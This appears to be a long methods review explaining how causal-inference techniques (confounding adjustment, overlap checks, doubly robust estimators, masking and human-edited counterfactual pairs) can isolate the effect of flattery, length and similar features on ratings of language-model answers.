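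Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts per condition, and tried this in an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong. They randomly assembled messages from several arguments, each with many wordings, making 555,660 different texts possible. Mentioning an earlier American commitment to Hong Kong raised support by 5.2 points out of 100 in the first run and by 2.7 in a repeat the following year. A critic might object that texts about the commitment often included dates, which could make it seem long-standing. Because the wordings varied, the researchers could label the texts for dates afterwards and adjust for them without running a new experiment, which changed the estimated effects to 4.7 and 2.5 points.

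Records of AI ratings include many texts, so they mostly avoid the single-text problem. Aliasing is still a problem, because a language model produces an answer's compliment, length and tone together, in much the same style each time, rather than combining them at random.

### When the rival answer affects the vote

Fong and Grimmer also assume that a person's response depends only on the text that person reads. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. Votes between two answers violate it by design, because whether an answer wins also depends on the answer it is compared with.

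*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) avoids this problem by treating the prompt and both answers together as the text. Each person has a potential choice for every possible combination of the three. The assumption then holds for this combined text, but flattery has a different effect against each possible rival answer. The Bradley–Terry formula restores a single effect by assuming that each answer's score stays the same whatever answer it is compared with.

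Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the same assumption for whole models, using 1.8 million votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024. They had a specific reason to expect trouble. A listener who compares two recordings of the same piece of music will attend to the few details in which they differ, so the better recording should win more reliably than its general appeal implies. Language models come in families of near-copies, and the same thing might happen with them. The researchers added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

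$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k\,(s_i - s_j)$$

Here s is a model's score, and k is fixed at 1 for unrelated models. A k above 1 means votes are more one-sided than the scores predict. The estimated k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, whereas the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

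A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 55% to 57% and a predicted 70% to 76%. These departures are modest, and correcting for them barely changes the ranking. Their size is also uncertain. Voters called ties more often between related models, and the multiplier for versions falls to 1.21 when the analysis keeps all ties. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Still, all of these estimates are above 1, and a check that compares head-to-head results with results against shared opponents, without fitting any scores, finds an effect in the same direction.

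Similar wording seems to explain much of why votes between related models are more decisive. In the 2025 votes, pairs of models whose answers were one standard deviation more alike in wording had votes about 12% more decisive, and knowing which models were related then added almost nothing. In the 2024 votes, whether models were related still mattered after accounting for wording. Bakshi and colleagues can't tell whether voters focus on the differences between similar answers or have varied tastes in the qualities that related models share. If voters' tastes vary, they would cancel out in comparisons between related models and add noise to all other comparisons.

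If the pattern extends from models to single answers, many studies of features may overstate how much a feature changes votes between answers that differ in many ways. These studies, which a later section describes, compare answers that are nearly identical except for the feature. An answer with a compliment worth 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale should win 62% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. With a multiplier of 1.37, it would win 66% against a near-copy but 62% against an answer that differed in many ways. Whether the pattern extends to single answers is unresolved. Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 in human choices between summaries from the same model, but the effect was not clear in the training part of those data alone.

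Rating answers separately doesn't remove interference if they appear on the same screen. In the PRISM dataset, where people rated two to four answers at a time, ratings of answers from two versions of one model tended to be high or low together (a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models, after accounting for other influences). The answers may have been alike, so this doesn't prove that one rating influenced another. Earlier messages can also interfere. Meta's developers found that good feeling from previous turns carried over into ratings of the latest one. Someone who has read "Great question!" several hundred times may hardly notice it any more. We can learn little about the effect of flattery on that person from an experiment in which each participant sees one flattering answer.

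### Who writes the prompt and who votes

Random assignment accounts for differences between readers, but most records of AI approval lack it. Chatbot Arena selects the models without regard to the visitor's tastes, but the visitor chooses the question, which shapes both answers.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialized questions, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. Suppose experts and laypeople both rate plain answers 3 points, but experts rate technical answers 4 and laypeople rate them 2. If 90 of 100 experts and 10 of 100 laypeople receive a technical answer, and everyone else receives a plain one, technical answers average 3.8 points and plain ones 3.0. Jargon then appears to add 0.8 points, even though its average effect on these 200 people is zero.

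Side-by-side votes reduce the problem because the same person judges both answers to the same question, so a generous rater is generous to both. But a pair is informative only if one answer uses jargon and the other doesn't, and the people whose questions produce such pairs may not be typical. The result describes those people and may not hold for others.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a severe case with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Some of its prompts are requests for help and others are attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. The original annotators judged the first kind on helpfulness and the second on harmlessness, so the researchers used a version with artificial labels that also covers the opposite combinations. They trained three reward models, which were given each rater's goal, and varied how often that goal matched the type of prompt in the training data. When the two always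 matched, all three models scored just under 55% accuracy on mismatched cases, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) describes the same difficulty on social media. People who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on such ratings may learn that some hateful text is good. The paper's solution is to use ratings from paid annotators who receive texts at random. Many existing datasets meet this condition.

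That remedy works well for jargon or length, but I would trust it less for sycophancy.

Assigning conversations to annotators at random removes the confounding, but it also changes the treatment, because annotators then judge answers written for someone else. An annotator may find it embarrassing when a chatbot agrees with a stranger or praises a stranger's poem, even though the poet would have been delighted. In a better design, people would write their own prompts and then see a randomly chosen version of the answer.

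Even that design doesn't control who votes, because users decide whether to vote after reading the answer. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with an answer whether or not it flatters them. Without flattery, 10% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users vote thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With flattery, 20% of satisfied users vote, perhaps to return the kindness, while the rate among dissatisfied users stays at 10%. The share of votes that are positive rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody likes the answers any better. Counting all users who saw each version, including those who didn't vote, would reveal what had happened. When as few as one user in a thousand votes, small differences in who votes can easily outweigh differences in what people think.

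### Aliasing and overlap in AI answers

Every feature whose effect could be mistaken for that of flattery is in the text. If someone suggests that warmth explains the effect, researchers can go back and measure warmth, an advantage they don't have when studying diet, for example. Fong and Grimmer made this kind of check with tweets by President Trump. Tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton scored 45 points lower among Democrats than other tweets, on a scale from −200 to 200. The attacking tweets also used less positive language, and adjusting for that reduced the difference to 34 points among Democrats and from 19 to 15 among Republicans.

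But adjusting for everything that accompanies a feature can remove part of the feature itself. Fong and Grimmer warn against adjusting for the tone of a negative advertisement, because the unpleasant tone is a consequence of being negative and so is part of the treatment. The same issue arises with warmth and flattery. Someone who thinks of a compliment as a warm act will not adjust for warmth, while someone who wants to know whether praise works even when delivered flatly will. Their estimates will differ because they define flattery differently.

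Interaction is easy to find in AI answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that people want summaries to be more concise than creative writing, so cutting a hundred words may improve a summary but make a story worse. Movva and colleagues found that jokes help on some platforms and hurt on others. An average effect over many prompts is still valid, but it applies to that set of prompts, so a developer whose users mostly want summaries should not rely on a figure from people who mostly wanted stories.

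Estimating the isolated effect also requires overlap, meaning that for each combination of other features included in the average, some answers must have the feature and some must lack it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that complete answers usually need some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. Similarly, a model seldom replies to a formal work question in a casual tone. If a combination never occurs, any estimate for it comes from the statistical model's assumptions rather than from the data.

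Features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated are also hard to separate. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of scored AI answers, scores for truthfulness and for following instructions have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar labelled pairs from this dataset with a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on selections in which the two scores were more or less strongly correlated, and tested them on pairs where the correlation was reversed. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated scores, 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy stayed between 67% and 70% at every level of correlation, so a developer who tested only on similar data would have noticed little wrong. With unlimited data the reward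 models could in principle have separated the two features, since no combination was entirely missing.

Some features can't satisfy overlap because they exist only when the treatment is present. A compliment can be specific or vague, for example, but an answer without a compliment has neither property. Fong and Grimmer say researchers can either measure the extra feature and adjust for it, or treat it as part of the treatment and average over it. The second is more natural for flattery. The estimate is then the average effect of this model's own mix of specific and vague compliments.

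Researchers can also estimate the effect only on answers that already flatter, which was 0.32 in the earlier example. This requires a plain counterpart for each kind of flattering answer, but not a flattering counterpart for each kind of plain answer, so Lin and colleagues suggest it when overlap is doubtful. They also consider overlap reasonable to assume in practice, because any numerical description of the rest of the text leaves something out and so can't determine with certainty whether the feature is present. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) are less optimistic in *The Confounder Trap*, because a description detailed enough to capture the aliases may also reveal the feature. The next section covers how analysts handle this conflict.

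### Can an answer get longer with nothing added?

A writer can lengthen an answer by repeating a point, adding an example, inserting warnings, or choosing wordier phrases. The examples so far have not distinguished between these methods, but readers may like an added example and dislike repetition. "The effect of length" is then an average over the methods used, and it changes when a new model lengthens its answers differently.

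Epidemiologists have argued for years about the same difficulty with body weight. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman, who object that the outcome a person would have had at a body mass index of 20 is "too vague a concept", because the person could reach that index through exercise or liposuction, which could affect mortality differently. On this view, researchers should study the effects of exercise or liposuction instead of the effect of weight. The article objects that this rule would prevent epidemiologists from calling obesity or high cholesterol a cause of anything, even though medicine has learned a great deal from studying such states.

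*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal to randomly assign people to several treatments that reduce weight by different means. If all of them improve health by similar amounts, weight loss itself is probably the cause. Researchers could apply the same test to AI answers by lengthening the same answers with repetition, examples or warnings, then comparing the ratings. If all three raised ratings equally, raters would seem to reward length itself. If only examples did, it would be misleading to say that raters like length.

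Another response is to define the effect of a feature as the effect of changing which texts people see, rather than of editing a single text. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, use the case of a lecturer who hopes that a better course description will attract more students. The effect of one exact description is impossible to estimate, because hardly any description occurs twice, and useless to know, because no university wants every course to have the same one. They define the effect of formality by comparing what happens when students more often see descriptions that readers would call formal with what happens when they more often see the others. This comparison uses only existing texts, so it doesn't require imagining a paragraph that is formal and otherwise unchanged.

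This gives the effect of length a definite meaning, but one that depends on the texts being studied. If the longer answers in a collection are long because they contain examples, the shift will measure the effect of adding examples. Wibisono and Wang therefore separate content, which has to stay fixed, from style, which a writer may change. For instance, a writer can make the description of a statistics course livelier but can't turn it into a description of organic chemistry. This distinction is hard to apply to length, because an extra worked example might be style to an expert and essential content to a beginner. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also points out that many requests have no well-defined expected length, so there is no neutral length from which to measure an excess.

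Correctness can sometimes be changed without changing anything else. Changing "17 × 24 = 418" to "17 × 24 = 408" corrects the answer by altering one digit. But the effect of correctness depends on which errors the incorrect answers contain, since a rater will notice "17 × 24 = 9" at once and may well accept "17 × 24 = 418". In an answer that depends on a long argument, correcting an early mistake may change every later step, as well as the answer's length and how much confidence it can reasonably express.

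In the multiplication example, a rater who doesn't do the multiplication can't tell the two versions apart and should rate them equally. Correctness can raise this rater's ratings only through features that accompany it, such as a clear derivation. Its isolated effect on raters who check nothing is therefore zero, even though its natural effect on them may be large.

### How much of length's effect passes through completeness

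Longer answers are often more complete, and completeness is a good reason for approval. A critic who complains of length bias means the approval that remains once the added content has received its due. Suppose, for answers to one question, that raters give 3 points plus 0.2 for a long answer and 1.0 for a complete one. If 70% of long answers are complete and 20% of short ones are, long answers score higher by

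$$0.2 + 1.0 \times (0.7 - 0.2) = 0.7$$

The total effect of length is 0.7, assuming that nothing else differs between long and short answers. Of this, 0.5 passes through completeness. If completeness deserves its full point, only the remaining 0.2 is length bias. A study that reported all 0.7 as bias would overstate the bias more than threefold, and a developer who penalized length by 0.7 would train the model to leave things out.

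Statisticians call completeness a mediator here. The usual theory of mediation relies on how someone would respond to a long answer that had the completeness of a short one. Fong and Grimmer object that a text's words determine all its features, so length can't vary separately from completeness within a single text. It can vary separately between different texts, so we can compare a complete short answer with a complete long one, or an incomplete short answer with a padded version of it. The 0.2 is then an isolated effect of length, with completeness among the features held equal under P*.

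*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applies mediation to a ranking of chatbots. A language model, not a person, judges each chatbot's answers against those of a baseline model. The researchers fit a regression with terms for the chatbot, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. The result estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Because the method treats length as a mediator and removes its effect, it estimates the effect of which chatbot wrote the answer, not the effect of length.

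The correction made the ranking much harder to manipulate. One GPT-4 model's win rate had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be brief or detailed, and after the correction it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. But the regression has no term for completeness. If detailed answers won partly because they included something useful, the regression attributed some of that benefit to length, and the correction removed it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) adds that the method doesn't check whether the chatbot's answers overlap in length with the baseline's. If the chatbot's answers are always much longer, the corrected figure is an estimate for answers of a length it has never produced.

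Measuring completeness and comparing equally complete answers would avoid the first of these errors but can introduce another. A short answer that covers everything takes skill to write, and a long answer that still leaves something out probably contains irrelevant material. Among equally complete answers, the shorter ones may therefore be clearer and better organized. Unless the researcher also measures clarity and organization, their benefit is attributed to shortness, and raters who reward length could appear indifferent or even averse to it.

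## Adjusting statistically for the rest of the text

To estimate the isolated effect of flattery from existing ratings, an analyst has to compare flattering answers with plain ones that are otherwise alike. Nobody has a full list of the other features that raters respond to. An analyst can instead match answers on as full a description as possible, such as the hundreds of numbers with which a language model represents each answer, but a full description also includes the compliment. If an analyst can tell from the numbers which answers flatter, no plain answer will match a flattering one. A cruder description, such as the word count alone, allows many matches, but the matched answers may differ in warmth or correctness.

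### How little overlap a rich description leaves

Neubrander and colleagues call this problem the confounder trap and work out how bad it can get. Write b for the description of an answer and e(b) for its propensity score, which is the share of answers with that description that flatter. When e(b) is close to 0 or 1, nearly all such answers are of one kind and there is little to compare. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach in guessing from b whether an answer flatters. Then, for any α below one half,

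$$P(\alpha \le e(b) \le 1-\alpha) \;\le\; \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

The best guess about an answer is wrong with probability e(b) or 1 − e(b), whichever is smaller. For answers with e(b) between α and 1 − α, that probability is at least α. These answers therefore contribute at least α times their share to the total error R, so their share can't exceed R/α.

If R is 0.01 and α is 0.1, at most 10% of answers are usable, so at most 1,000 of 10,000 ratings help to separate flattery from everything else. Nobody can observe R, but a real classifier's error rate on new answers can't be lower than R (apart from sampling error), so an analyst can use that rate in the formula instead. With the same α, a classifier that is wrong 3% of the time limits the usable share to 30%.

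A high error rate doesn't prove that the description is good, since a description that omits everything important also makes flattery hard to guess. If flattering answers are longer, a good description will include length, and the classifier should then guess flattery better than chance. Nobody knows the ideal error rate, which is the one the classifier would have if it were given only the true confounders.

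### Combining two models of the ratings

There are two standard ways to adjust for a description. One is to fit an outcome model, g(z, b), that predicts the rating of an answer with flattery z and description b, and then average the predicted gain from flattery. The other is to reweight the answers. If short flattering answers are rare, each one counts for more, until the flattering and plain groups have the same mix of lengths. Lin and colleagues combine the two in a doubly robust estimator, which is right on average if either the outcome model or the weights are right:

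$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[g(1,b_i)-g(0,b_i)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma_i\,\big[Y_i-g(z_i,b_i)\big]$$

Here Y is the rating. The weight γ is 1/e(b) for a flattering answer and −1/(1 − e(b)) for a plain one. The second sum uses the outcome model's errors to correct its prediction.

Suppose again that raters give 3 points, plus 0.5 for flattery and 1.0 for length, and that 80 of 100 flattering answers and 30 of 100 plain ones are long. An outcome model that ignores length predicts 4.3 for flattering answers and 3.3 for plain ones, so the first sum gives an effect of 1.0, twice the true figure. The model's errors show what it missed:

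| Answers | Number | Average error | Weight | Number × error × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, long | 80 | +0.2 | 110/80 | +22 |
| Flattering, short | 20 | −0.8 | 90/20 | −72 |
| Plain, long | 30 | +0.7 | −110/30 | −77 |
| Plain, short | 70 | −0.3 | −90/70 | +27 |

The last column adds up to −100. Dividing by the 200 answers gives a correction of −0.5, which brings the estimate to the true 0.5. If the outcome model had been right instead, its errors would have averaged zero in every row, and wrong weights would not have biased the estimate.

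Double robustness doesn't help with a feature that is missing from the description b, because both models rely on b. It also depends on overlap. Each short flattering answer above has a weight of 4.5, but if only 1% of short answers were flattering, the weight would be 100 and one rater's bad mood could change the result.

Lin and colleagues measure both problems. Fidelity, σ², is the average squared error of the outcome model, and their overlap measure, ν², is the average squared weight. Smaller is better for both. A richer description usually lowers σ² and raises ν², so improving one tends to worsen the other. Together they limit the bias from omitted features:

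$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

C_Y stands for how much the omitted features would add to the prediction of ratings, and C_D for how much they would add to the weights. The analyst has to supply both, since the data can't reveal the effect of something nobody measured. The robustness value avoids choosing them in advance:

$$RV = \frac{|\hat\tau|}{\sigma\nu}$$

As long as C_Y × C_D is below the robustness value, omitted features can't reverse the sign of the effect. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.5 points and σ is 1. If half the answers with each description flatter, every weight is 2 or −2, so ν is 2 and the robustness value is 0.25. To reverse the sign, omitted features would need C_Y and C_D of about 0.5 each. If every propensity score is instead 0.01 or 0.99, ν is about 10 and the robustness value falls to 0.05, so they would need only about 0.22 each.

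To test the method against known effects, Lin and colleagues used ten categories of words, such as internet slang, to simulate helpfulness votes for Amazon reviews. They estimated each category's effect while adjusting for between two and nine of the others. As they added categories, the estimates moved towards the truth, fidelity improved and overlap worsened. The robustness value rose, so the gain in fidelity outweighed the loss of overlap. However, ten word categories capture fairly little of a review's text, and overlap never became a serious problem.

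Their second test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs and took the true difference between the drugs from a clinical trial. They adjusted for the posts' text using representations that ranged from word lists to large embeddings (the lists of numbers that language models produce). Nearly all the estimates had the right sign. But every 95% interval included both zero and the trial's result, so the test is weak evidence about which representation works best. It is more informative about overlap, which was far worse for one of the large embeddings than for any other representation. Compressing two of the embeddings to 200 numbers each moved their estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it.

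Lin and colleagues also show how to judge whether a robustness value is large. They removed word categories that probably mattered, such as exercise and healing, from one of the better representations and measured how much explanatory power it lost. They then masked drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts. Omitted features as important as these would not have reversed the estimate's sign. Sampling error could still have reversed it, because the robustness value doesn't account for sampling error.

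### Keeping only what predicts the rating

Another approach trains the description on the ratings. Features that don't affect ratings need no adjustment, and discarding them may also discard the clues that reveal flattery.

Pryzant and colleagues used an outcome model without weights. They fine-tuned a small language model to predict two outcomes for each text, one with the feature of interest and one without, and averaged the difference. Before fitting it, they trained a classifier to find texts with the feature that their word list had missed. They tested the method on Amazon music reviews with simulated clicks, where a positive review raised the chance of a click by 8 to 19 percentage points. Unadjusted estimates were off by 3.6 points on average, and estimates from the full method were off by 0.4. Using the classifier alone or the text adjustment alone left an error of about 2.5 points.

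All the estimates got worse quickly when fewer than 80% of the labels were correct. In a simulation where the true effect was −15 points and confounding made it look like +6, the full method gave +0.5. That is less misleading than +6, but an analyst would still have concluded that there was no large effect.

In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) reduce each text to two numbers: its predicted outcome with the feature and its predicted outcome without it. This should remove wording that signals the feature but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. They then estimate the propensity score from these two numbers and combine it with the predictions in a doubly robust estimator. The main advantage is that the errors of the outcome model and the propensity model multiply in the estimator's bias. If each model is off by 10%, the bias is on the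 order of 1%, so the outcome model can improve much more slowly as data is added than it could if it were used alone.

In simulations with a true effect of 0 or 1, the average bias of the outcome model alone reached 0.56, while that of Gui and Veitch's estimator stayed below 0.12. The estimator's nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, but the intervals from the outcome model alone almost never contained it.

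Both teams also studied whether polite complaints to a US financial regulator get prompter responses. Pryzant and colleagues estimated that politeness raises the chance of a timely response by 10 percentage points, and Gui and Veitch estimated 20. The unadjusted differences have opposite signs, +3 and −4 points respectively, although Gui and Veitch set out to follow the earlier team's procedure. Neubrander and colleagues report that the earlier team's code subtracts the treated outcome from the control outcome, the reverse of the usual order. That may explain the opposite signs, and if so, it also casts doubt on the 10-point benefit.

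Imai and Nakamura object to a detail of how Gui and Veitch train their network. It learns to predict the feature as well as the outcome, so that it won't discard confounders. Imai and Nakamura argue that this puts the feature back into the description and destroys overlap again. Their own method works as follows:

1. Have an open language model write each text, or repeat an existing text exactly, with no randomness in its choice of words.
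2. Save the model's internal representation of the text. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, they used the 4,096 numbers at the last token (a word or piece of a word).
3. Train a network to compress these numbers into a summary that predicts ratings, without asking it to predict the feature.
4. Estimate propensity scores from the summary, using texts that played no part in step 3.
5. Apply a doubly robust estimator to texts that the analyst held back from both steps.

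The method assumes that raters receive texts at random and that the feature can be read from the text. It also assumes separability: the other features that matter to raters neither determine the feature of interest nor change when it changes. If the feature of interest is a compliment, length can meet this condition, because a writer can add the compliment and trim another sentence. Warmth is harder to separate, because it is hard to imagine adding a compliment without making the answer warmer.

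Imai and Nakamura tested the method on 4,000 generated biographies of politicians with simulated ratings. When separability held, the method was less biased than the older ones, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. When they made the feature and the confounder overlap in meaning, every method failed, including theirs. Propensity scores close to zero were a sign of this failure in their method, but not a reliable sign in Gui and Veitch's.

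They also reanalysed the human ratings of congressional candidates that Fong and Grimmer had collected. Only 7% of the 5,291 ratings were of biographies that mentioned military service. The three methods gave very different effects on the 100-point scale:

| Method | Effect of military service | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| Pryzant and colleagues | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
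| Gui and Veitch | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

Nobody knows the true effect, but the estimate of 4.9 is close to the 3.2 and 4.0 that Fong and Grimmer found for their two military features, while the estimate of 45.7 is hardly believable. Under the two older methods, every propensity score was below 0.01 or above 0.99. The comparison doesn't show that using the generating model's own representation helped, because Imai and Nakamura ran all three methods themselves, and theirs used a much larger and newer language model than the other two.

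Repeating an existing text is useful for studying AI answers because companies don't publish the internal states of their closed models. An analyst can have an open model repeat a closed model's answers and use the open model's internal states instead. In Imai and Nakamura's simulations, estimates from repeated texts had about the same bias as estimates from newly written texts, and they varied less.

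Theory gives some support for training the summary on ratings alone. *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) studies summaries that keep all the information needed to remove confounding. In a simplified setting with normally distributed features, the summaries that predict the outcome leave the most overlap and those that predict the treatment leave the least. However, these results assume some overlap in the original data, and a complete text has none because it always determines whether the feature is present. A real network may also miss a feature that has a modest effect on noisy ratings, which can bias the estimate considerably if that feature is much more common in flattering answers.

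### Hiding the words that define the feature

Neubrander and colleagues keep the treatment prediction, but they delete the words that define the feature before computing the description, because those words make the prediction too easy. To study hedging, an analyst would delete "perhaps", "I think" and similar expressions, then describe the remaining text.

Deleting the hedging words and adjusting for the remaining text preserves overlap as long as, among answers alike in every confounder, the remaining text gives no further clue about whether the deleted words were there. Suppose every answer has between a 20% and an 80% chance of hedging, given the true confounders. The propensity score based on the remaining text is then an average of chances in that range, so it must also lie between 20% and 80%.

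Removing every trace of the feature from the description would also remove the confounders, which by definition predict the feature. Neubrander and colleagues tested a standard tool for this kind of erasure in simulations where each description was a mix of topics. It produced nearly perfect overlap, but the estimates were the same as with no adjustment. With the full description, 99.98% of documents had propensity scores outside 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting the words that define the feature reduced this to 1.7% and cut the mean squared error of the reweighting estimate by about four fifths.

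Deleting words breaks the grammar that language models rely on, so for those models the researchers replace each defining word with a blank placeholder. This weakens the guarantee, because the placeholders can themselves reveal the feature. If hedged answers contain one blank and confident answers contain none, the model can tell them apart by counting blanks. The researchers therefore train the model on the masked text but compute the final descriptions from the original text. They also penalize propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 during training.

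They tested this on about 13,500 Amazon products with real reviews and simulated outcomes. The table shows results for a yes-or-no outcome, in percentage points. Typical error is the root mean square error, which reflects both bias and variability.

| Method | Bias, weak confounding | Typical error | Bias, strong confounding | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 15.1 | 15.2 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
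| Pryzant and colleagues | 15.3 | 15.4 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| Gui and Veitch, extreme scores dropped | 5.1 | 15.5 | 4.9 | 16.7 |
| Masking with penalty | 2.9 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 10.7 |

Pryzant and colleagues' network, which learns from outcomes alone, removed none of the confounding here. Gui and Veitch's estimator had little bias, but its estimates varied widely between runs because only about 2% of its propensity scores were between 0.1 and 0.9. Masking had the smallest typical error in three of the four settings tested, including two with a continuous outcome.

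With masking, at least 87% of propensity scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9, partly because the penalty pushes them there. Without the penalty, only 16% to 27% fell in that range, but the typical error for the yes-or-no outcome was no larger. A high share in the range is therefore weaker evidence of real overlap when training pushes scores into it.

Masking suits hedging because a fairly short list of words accounts for most hedging, and a sentence keeps its meaning without them. Neubrander and colleagues applied masking to the same kind of consumer complaints. Before adjustment, hedged complaints were 3.3 percentage points less likely to get a timely response. After adjustment, they were 0.6 points less likely, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3.

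Flattery is harder to mask. An analyst can blank out "Great question!", but "someone with your experience will see the problem at once" contains no word that would belong on a list of flattering words. A diffuse tone like flattery may also come from what the answer leaves out, such as criticism. The rest of the text would then still reveal the feature, so the condition for masking would fail. For such features an analyst could use the penalty alone, which needs no word list. In the simulations, the penalty alone reduced error compared with no adjustment, but it did worse than the full method in three of four settings and has no comparable guarantee.

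### Building overlap into the question

Wibisono and Wang also avoid extreme weights by defining the effect as a shift in which texts people see. They score each text between ε and 1 − ε for how strongly it shows a feature, and they shift the mix towards high or low scores only among texts that are otherwise alike. If all the answers in such a group are equally flattering, shifting the mix changes nothing, so the group contributes zero to the effect. Reweighting would have given a few of those answers enormous weights.

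Wibisono and Wang's method has a milder form of the same problem. When searching through many features, it holds a single description of content fixed for all of them. This works if, among answers with the same content, those that score high on a feature don't also differ in other ways. If flattering answers are also warmer, the estimate covers the effect of flattery and warmth together, which Wibisono and Wang call a bundled policy. The method is also mainly for discovering the feature with the largest effect, so an analyst has to check the result on new data before relying on its size.

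### What to report for preference data

For choices between two answers, *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the prompt as the confounder and the pair of answers as the treatment. A description used for adjustment should therefore cover the prompt and both answers, and the classifier should predict which answer flatters more.

An analyst should report how accurately a classifier predicts the feature from the description, and plot the propensity scores for answers with and without the feature. If the analyst drops answers with extreme scores, readers need to know how many were dropped and what kind they were, because the estimate no longer covers them. Bounds can show how much the dropped answers might have changed the result. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, flattery adds an average of 0.4 points to the 60% of flattering answers that have plain counterparts.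 The other 40% have an average rating of 4.2, and without flattery their average could have been anything from 1 to 5. The average effect on all flattering answers is then between −0.08 and 1.52, so the data alone don't establish that flattery raised ratings.

A robustness value for omitted features means little without a comparison. The analyst can provide one by removing a feature that clearly matters, such as length, from the description and reporting how much explanatory power the description loses. A critic who suspects that warmth explains the result can then ask whether warmth is likely to matter more than length.

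The analyst should also report the estimate using several representations of the rest of the text, such as a short list of measured features, a full embedding, a compressed embedding and a summary trained on ratings. The analyst should choose these before seeing the effects, because choosing afterward would make it easy to publish only the most convenient estimate. Similar estimates are reassuring only if the representations miss different information. If all four fail to capture whether an answer is correct, they could all produce the same wrong estimate.

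When the overlap is too poor for these methods, the analyst can still report associations without claiming that they are causal. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports associations for two collections of answers to research questions, and checks whether the association with citation diversity depends on an answer's length. It notes that an AI judge can learn to rely on a feature whether or not that feature causes anyone's preference.

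## Rewriting and steering answers to change one feature

When a researcher can't find enough existing answers to match with the flattering ones, they can write the missing matches. The aim is to create counterfactual pairs, in which the two answers differ in only one feature. If raters score the flattering answers in such pairs 0.3 points higher on average, the flattery caused the difference. The researcher doesn't need to describe the rest of the text, because it is the same in both answers. But it is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others.

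### Pairs edited by people

*A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) starts with two real survey answers in favour of gun control. One respondent demands immediate legislation and calls guns "weapons of murder". The other is unsure of the best approach and suggests that some basic legislation "could be a start". The second answer shows more intellectual humility, which means admitting that one's beliefs may be wrong and respecting other people's. Its language is also much less colourful. If randomly chosen readers respond differently to the two answers, either property could be the reason.

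To separate them, the researchers recruited three groups of people:

1. Writers gave their opinions on gun control, climate change or immigration. Some had instructions to show humility and others had instructions not to, which produced 176 humble texts and 167 others.
2. Editors reversed the humility of each text and tried to keep everything else. They could copy and paste the original so that even its typos survived.
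3. Evaluators rated the originals and the edits on five-point scales, without being limited to one version of the argument.

The estimate compares each original text i only with its own edits:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar Y_i^{\text{humble}} - \bar Y_i^{\text{not humble}}\right)$$

Each Ȳ is the average rating of one kind of version, and N is the number of originals. The edits of a colourful original are also colourful, so the effect of colour on ratings cancels out in the subtraction.

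Evaluators also rated how humble the texts were. The researchers dropped the edits that had moved humility in the wrong direction, about 6% of the total, which left 6,195 evaluations of 1,682 texts. Humility made arguments seem less aggressive by 0.57 points, less informative by 0.17 and less persuasive to the reader by 0.16. It had no clear effect on how articulate the text seemed, how enjoyable a conversation with its writer would be, or how persuasive others would find it. The effect on aggressiveness is well established, but the effects on informativeness and persuasiveness would probably not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing six outcomes.

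The check on humility can't show whether the editors also changed other features. The edited gun control text keeps "weapons of murder" but changes "immediately" to "soon" and grows from 25 words to 38. The softer demand might count as part of humility, but the extra length doesn't, so if readers care about length, the estimate includes that effect too.

Tierney and colleagues also used their experiment to test whether statistical adjustment could recover a known effect. They selected texts so that respectfulness was correlated with humility, and altered the ratings so that respectfulness affected them. Reweighting based on simple word counts came close to the known effect, but the estimators of Pryzant and colleagues and of Gui and Veitch, which both rely on language models, did not.

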